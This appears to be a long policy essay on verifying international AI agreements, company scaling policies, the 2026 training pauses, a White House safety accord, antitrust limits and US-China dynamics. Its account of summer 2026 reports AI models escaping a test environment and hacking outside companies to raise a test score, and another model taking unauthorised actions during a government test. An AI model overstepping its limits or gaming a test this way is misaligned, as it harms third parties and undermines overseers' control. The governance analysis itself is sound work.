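Chips are easier to track than data centres because so few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking each chip from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. If allowed into declared sites, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, all with existing technology.

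The weak point is the inventory of chips that already exist when a treaty begins. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, but that would still leave around a million. If a state managed to gather a million H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month. Once a treaty controls new production, however, the hidden stock can only shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete.

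Monitoring electricity use is one way to look for smaller sites, including groups of them that share a training run over the internet. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies sites as small as 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Such a site uses about as much electricity as 20 American households and runs day and night. Most businesses use far less at night, so a small AI site with its own meter stands out.

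Utilities already detect hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that each used roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The provincial utility compared the power it sent into each part of the network with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A small site that shares a larger customer's power supply is much harder to pick out, so inspectors would have to visit buildings in person. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about as many visits as its workplace safety agency already makes, around 30,000 a year. The study leaves out sites that generate their own power.

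The method works best for a government policing its own territory. A foreign government would need data from a utility that may answer to the state under suspicion. British Columbia's utility wanted to find the thieves, but a state utility might help hide a secret national project. Satellites don't require the utility's cooperation, so their limit of about 10 MW matters a great deal between rivals.

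### Checking what known chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors can add up the chips' working time, a method called compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how it used 6.9 million of them, the other 300,000 would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations at 40 per cent of rated speed. That is below a limit of 10²⁴, but three such months would exceed it, so inspectors would have to keep a running total.

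To prove how it used the chips, the operator could let a verifier rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work and compare the results. The verifier would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks.

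| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| security features in chips | keep records of the chip's work | a rival may not trust the manufacturer |
| network taps | record the data that chips exchange | needs new devices and software |
| physical sensors | compare power use with declared work | needs a trusted site for the analysis |
| whistleblower programmes | reward and protect staff who report violations | depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
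| interviews with staff | look for inconsistent answers | some people lie well |
| national intelligence | uses spies and intercepted messages | hard to prove to other countries |

Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If each of the six layers independently had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape them all only about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). The true figure would probably be higher, because a state able to silence its whistleblowers could also coach its staff for interviews.

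The checks that depend on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 hardware methods, likewise finds that the methods a treaty would need most are still in research and development. These include meters built into chips, proofs of what a training run did, and remote off switches. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful because inspectors with physical access can do much of what the missing technology would do.

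A meter built into every chip would be AI's closest equivalent to a segregated ballast tank. A handful of manufacturers would install it, inspectors could check it before the chip was sold, and a developer would have to tamper with the hardware to break the rule. Chips also become obsolete much faster than tankers, so metered chips could replace the existing stock within years. If enough countries bought only metered chips, manufacturers might stop making any others.

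This tipping effect would be weaker between the United States and China. Tanker owners wanted to serve ports everywhere, but China is building its own chip industry, and neither country would readily trust a meter the other had designed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods both trust. It concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take further research, testing and talks with governments and companies.

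Baker and colleagues worry that verification might also leak secrets, slow useful innovation or concentrate power in whoever controls the system. A government that wanted to disable a rival's economy would be tempted to use an off switch for every advanced chip. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to the largest users of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

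### Algorithms and internal use

Even a complete count of chips would not show what developers had learned to do with them. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, as in the earlier example, a site with 1,000 chips that now needs ten months to reach that capability would need about five weeks in three years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

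*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research itself, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable. Experiments that need many chips leave traces, but a few researchers with a good idea may not. The problem resembles that of biological weapons more than chemical weapons, because the forbidden work looks like ordinary science and its product is easy to copy.

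Internal use is similarly hard to see, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research on chips that inspectors have already counted. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting in outside evaluators so that rivals learn of this progress sooner. But Wagman points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that evaluators in American laboratories do not tell the United States what China is doing, or reassure China about the United States.

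### How much detection is enough

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that verification need not be perfect if cheating is likely enough to come to light and costly enough when it does. Suppose cheating brings a gain *G* if nobody notices and a penalty *P* if somebody does, and detection cancels the gain. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is greater than

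*G* / (*G* + *P*)

Verification has to be better when the prize for winning a race is larger. If the gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are both 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. If the gain is 90 and the penalty is still 10, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent, which would take seven independent checks that each worked 30 per cent of the time.

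Detection also has to come early enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Scientists reported the illegal CFC-11 five years after emissions began to rise, and the ozone layer will recover only slightly later as a result. The same delay would be too long in an AI race like Gan's, which lasts 18 months.

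## What AI companies and governments have tried since 2023

AI developers wrote most of the first rules for advanced AI themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safety measures to what its models could do. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Each policy binds only the company that writes it, so each company has to decide what it will do if a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards.

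### From pausing alone to pausing if others do

In a commitment quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic at first promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, regardless of what its rivals did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below an acceptable level. Each company set that level for itself, and nobody had the power to check whether the companies kept their promises.

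Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. The April text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

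Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer make a strong case that even hackers backed by leading states could not steal and misuse its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work and an outside review. It says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations.

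An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, left them unchanged.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the same level has strong safeguards | match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
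| One competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always allowed itself to revise the policy in this way if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks how far the company broke its promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an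 excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. In April 2025 it added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards.

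In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind called the safety of advanced AI a global public good. It said that some precautions do much less for society if only one developer takes them, and that its adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The three companies have different defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival's behaviour gives it a reason to lower them. Anthropic has no duty to delay a highly capable model unless the company is clearly ahead or has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. The second condition resembles a minimum participation clause that requires everyone to join. If each of five competitors independently has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 59 per cent. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest because it does not specify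 how many others must act or what the company would do if they did not.

### How one clause can hold standards up or pull them down

In the first section's game of two developers, if one promises to be careful whatever happens, its rival gets 4 points for going fast and 3 for being careful. If it instead promises to be careful only as long as its rival is, the rival can expect just 1 point for going fast, because both will then go fast, so the rival does better by being careful. The condition also protects the cautious developer, which gets 1 point instead of 0 if the rival goes fast anyway. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a conditional promise works only if the developer notices in time that its rival is going fast.

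Under this protection, one developer's mistake can lead both to lower their safeguards. Suppose that at each new release, each of two developers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards. After ten releases, the chance that neither has made this mistake is about 36 per cent. If one developer lowers its safeguards by mistake, the other then has a real reason to lower its own.

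OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival limits how far its safeguards can fall. Suppose three developers follow this rule and their safeguards deserve scores of 90, 80 and 40 out of 100. The first two could drop no lower than 41, but the least careful developer would still set the standard for everyone. The limit also depends on each developer judging its rivals fairly, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. Suppose two developers each have safeguards worth 50, but each rates the other's 10 points too low. The first thinks the second is at 40, so it drops to 41. The second then thinks the first is at 31, so it drops to 32. Both could keep lowering their safeguards while believing they were the more careful one.

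Anthropic has tried to make such decisions harder to take quietly. If it goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish its comparison with them and report what it did to seek regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, approval must come from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders decide whether to accept the safety staff's recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

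### What breaking one's own policy costs

A company can change a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was harmless, and Anthropic had a sensible reason for wanting less rushed tests, but it responded by extending its own deadline to six months. It now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, though the only penalty for a bad review would be damage to its reputation.

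California has made safety policies legally binding for large AI developers. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required them to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act also protects whistleblowers. It defines a large developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

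These laws have two limitations. A Californian developer can still weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a rival clause remains lawful. The penalties are also small. By the formula for deterring a cheat, a developer that could save $20 million by skipping a safeguard and faced a $1 million penalty would expect to profit unless the chance of detection exceeded 95 per cent. Reputational damage and lawsuits raise the real cost of being caught, but by an uncertain amount.

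### The summer of 2026

Within a few months, several developers went from defending their own policies to asking for a way to slow down together. The table lists what each step required.

| Step in 2026 | Who has to do what | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, 4 June | nobody | nobody | none |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | nobody | nobody | none |
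| OpenAI's training pause, August | OpenAI pauses some training for about two weeks | OpenAI, with outside reviews of the incident behind it | reputation |
| Anthropic's training pause, disclosed by 2 September | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks | Anthropic, with an outside review of the incidents | reputation |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic gives outside evaluators regular access, and OpenAI says it will too | the evaluators | reputation |
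| White House accord, 29 September | six companies set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | auditors whom the companies hire | no set penalty |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Anthropic as the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause and to verify that everyone had done so. It also disclosed at the time that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

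Seven weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face and another company to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. *Pacing the Frontier* followed within days. Its signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signatories he had spoken to were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause. He thinks the companies want the option to pause later, with a third party's support.

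OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. In August it concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the models the company was building. The threshold did lead OpenAI to pause, but OpenAI alone decided whether a model had crossed it, how long to pause and what the next threshold would be. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of an advanced training run before continuing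 it, though OpenAI was still working out the details.

Anthropic's pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies asked METR to review what had gone wrong. The pauses are the best evidence so far that leading developers can give up some speed during a race. But each company was responding to its own accident, and Anthropic's pause had lasted weeks before the company disclosed it, so rivals could not have matched it during that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

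### Amodei's plan and its supporters

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity. Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also published a plan proposing that developers give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, so that they could watch safety work as closely as employees do. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

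OpenAI began embedded assessments by outside groups in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such rules matter because these evaluators could face the same temptation as New York's garages. Anthropic's policy for choosing reviewers of its risk reports is a useful model. It excludes groups with a financial interest in the company and says that a reviewer's income should not depend entirely on AI developers. Reviewers can publish criticism if they keep confidential information secret.

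Amodei also wanted the leading developers to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. Among agreements that include authoritarian states, he thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

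In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up anything it seemed to want, and the agreement included no inspections. Limiting the speed of AI development would require far more of both governments.

### Washington's answer

The Trump administration had already restrained individual developers that summer, without setting common rules. Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A wilful violation of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. But restraining one developer at a time does little to solve a collective-action problem, because that developer's rivals can get ahead. It also leaves companies unsure what the rules are. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter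 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework under which the government was reviewing advanced models.

Trump pushed back against calls to slow AI development, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. The accord of 29 September was a compromise that did not limit the pace of development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

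The accord had no dates until December, when the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the following timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company needs | Due by |
|---|---|
| a team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | end of December 2026 |
| an auditor from outside the company | end of December 2026 |
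| a public schedule for introducing technical safeguards | end of December 2026 |
| basic company standards for those safeguards | end of January 2027 |
| a compliance review by an independent committee of its board | end of January 2027 |

The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last item is only an aim. A company could meet every deadline and still develop AI as fast as it can.

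The accord could still make later rules easier. Six rivals have agreed to complete the same tasks by the same dates, and their auditors will learn how to inspect an AI developer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. A binding version would need a penalty, a common audit standard and wider coverage, since Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese developers are outside the accord.

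### What rivals can lawfully agree

American antitrust law limits how far developers can solve the problem among themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can bring criminal fines of $100 million or more for companies and up to ten years in prison for executives, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by their effect on competition.

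Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that Congress, not the engineers, could decide whether competition was bad for safety.

Agreements between rivals can also make products more dangerous. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled by agreeing not to restrain one another's work on it. A ban on secret agreements therefore protects the public from companies that want to avoid competing on safety.

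| What AI developers might do | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| pause independently | low |
| lobby together for a law | low, because the law protects joint petitions to government |
| share safety research or agree on common tests | moderate, and higher if the tests shut out competitors |
| agree on a maximum pace or a joint delay | high without legal authority |
| obey a speed limit set by law | low |

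Even a public promise to slow down if others do may carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis had explained on a call with analysts how it would end a price war if the rival went along. A developer that offers to match its rivals' safeguards has a much better defence, because it is offering customers a safer product, but an offer to match a rival's delay is closer to an invitation to collude.

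Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. He is right about monitoring, outside evaluators and a company's own pauses, but not about the joint speed limit that Amodei describes. Congress could exempt such a limit from antitrust law or impose it directly. The president could also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under the agreement. Anthropic seems aware of the difficulty, since it has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing.

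### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

Critics suspect that leading developers want rules to keep out smaller competitors. Compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A safety programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.01 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $100 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earns $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI have also prepared to sell shares to the public, which gives them further reason to look responsible.

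Regulators can reduce the compliance burden by exempting companies that cannot build the most dangerous models. California does this with its revenue threshold, and Anthropic also recommends exempting smaller developers. But a revenue threshold could exempt a small developer with a very dangerous model, so an exemption based on tested capability would be safer.

Less competition can also have a benefit in a dangerous race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms put a larger share of their resources into safety when there are fewer of them. Customers would still face higher prices and less choice. The critics' concern is a good reason to keep leading developers from writing the tests that their competitors must pass, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary. Common rules can also suit racing firms for the less cynical reason that they ease the pressure on all of them.

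### Whether companies could simply stop

The summer's pauses show that executives who believe AI is developing too fast can, to some extent, slow their own companies. OpenAI now also requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. With the same chips, a ten-week training run would take about 12 weeks. OpenAI accepted that delay without any agreement from its rivals, so developers cannot blame competition for every precaution they fail to take.

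A company that stopped for a year could lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that kept going, and in Gan's model those rivals would slow down only partly in response. *Pacing the Frontier* cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no developer can slow down alone. Its signatories have an interest in saying so, but the claim agrees with what the formal models predict for a long pause. The pauses of a few weeks do not test that prediction.

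### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where openly published models are closing the gap. How long China would take to catch up depends on the size of the American lead and how much the United States slows down.

| American speed, as a share of China's | Months until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 90% | 60 |
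| 75% | 24 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 0% (full pause) | 6 |

The true times could be longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might progress more slowly if those models improved more slowly. They could be shorter if the lead is smaller than it looks.

Amodei similarly argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all restraint, because a short pause or a slight slowdown would use up only part of a lead. Anthropic's commitment to delay while it is clearly ahead follows the same reasoning. The argument does not hold for a long or drastic slowdown, because the United States would then need China to slow down too and a way to check that it had.

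### Whether a slowdown aims to contain China

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as attempts to disrupt the supply chain. American export controls on advanced chips are an obvious example of such disruption. If the United States, as the leader in AI, then proposes that everyone slow down, China can reasonably suspect that the purpose is to preserve that lead.

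Amodei's plan gives some support to this suspicion. He wants democracies to coordinate, has long favoured restricting chip exports to China, and recommends a speed limit partly because the United States would lose little strategic advantage. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But a state with enough missiles to retaliate is safe even if its rival has more, whereas a state that is behind in AI may not be, and a common speed limit would keep it behind.

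The charge that regulation simply holds China back is weaker against rules that apply equally to American and Chinese developers and allow inspectors from both countries. An American developer that had to delay a model until it passed a safety test would also lose some of its lead. China accepted that AI poses international dangers when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither step committed China to slowing down.

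China would probably need something in return for accepting an offer, such as access to chips. American officials would be reluctant to agree, because the chips would help China catch up if the agreement failed. They could release the chips gradually as inspections confirmed that China was complying, so that neither country had to trust the other fully at the start.
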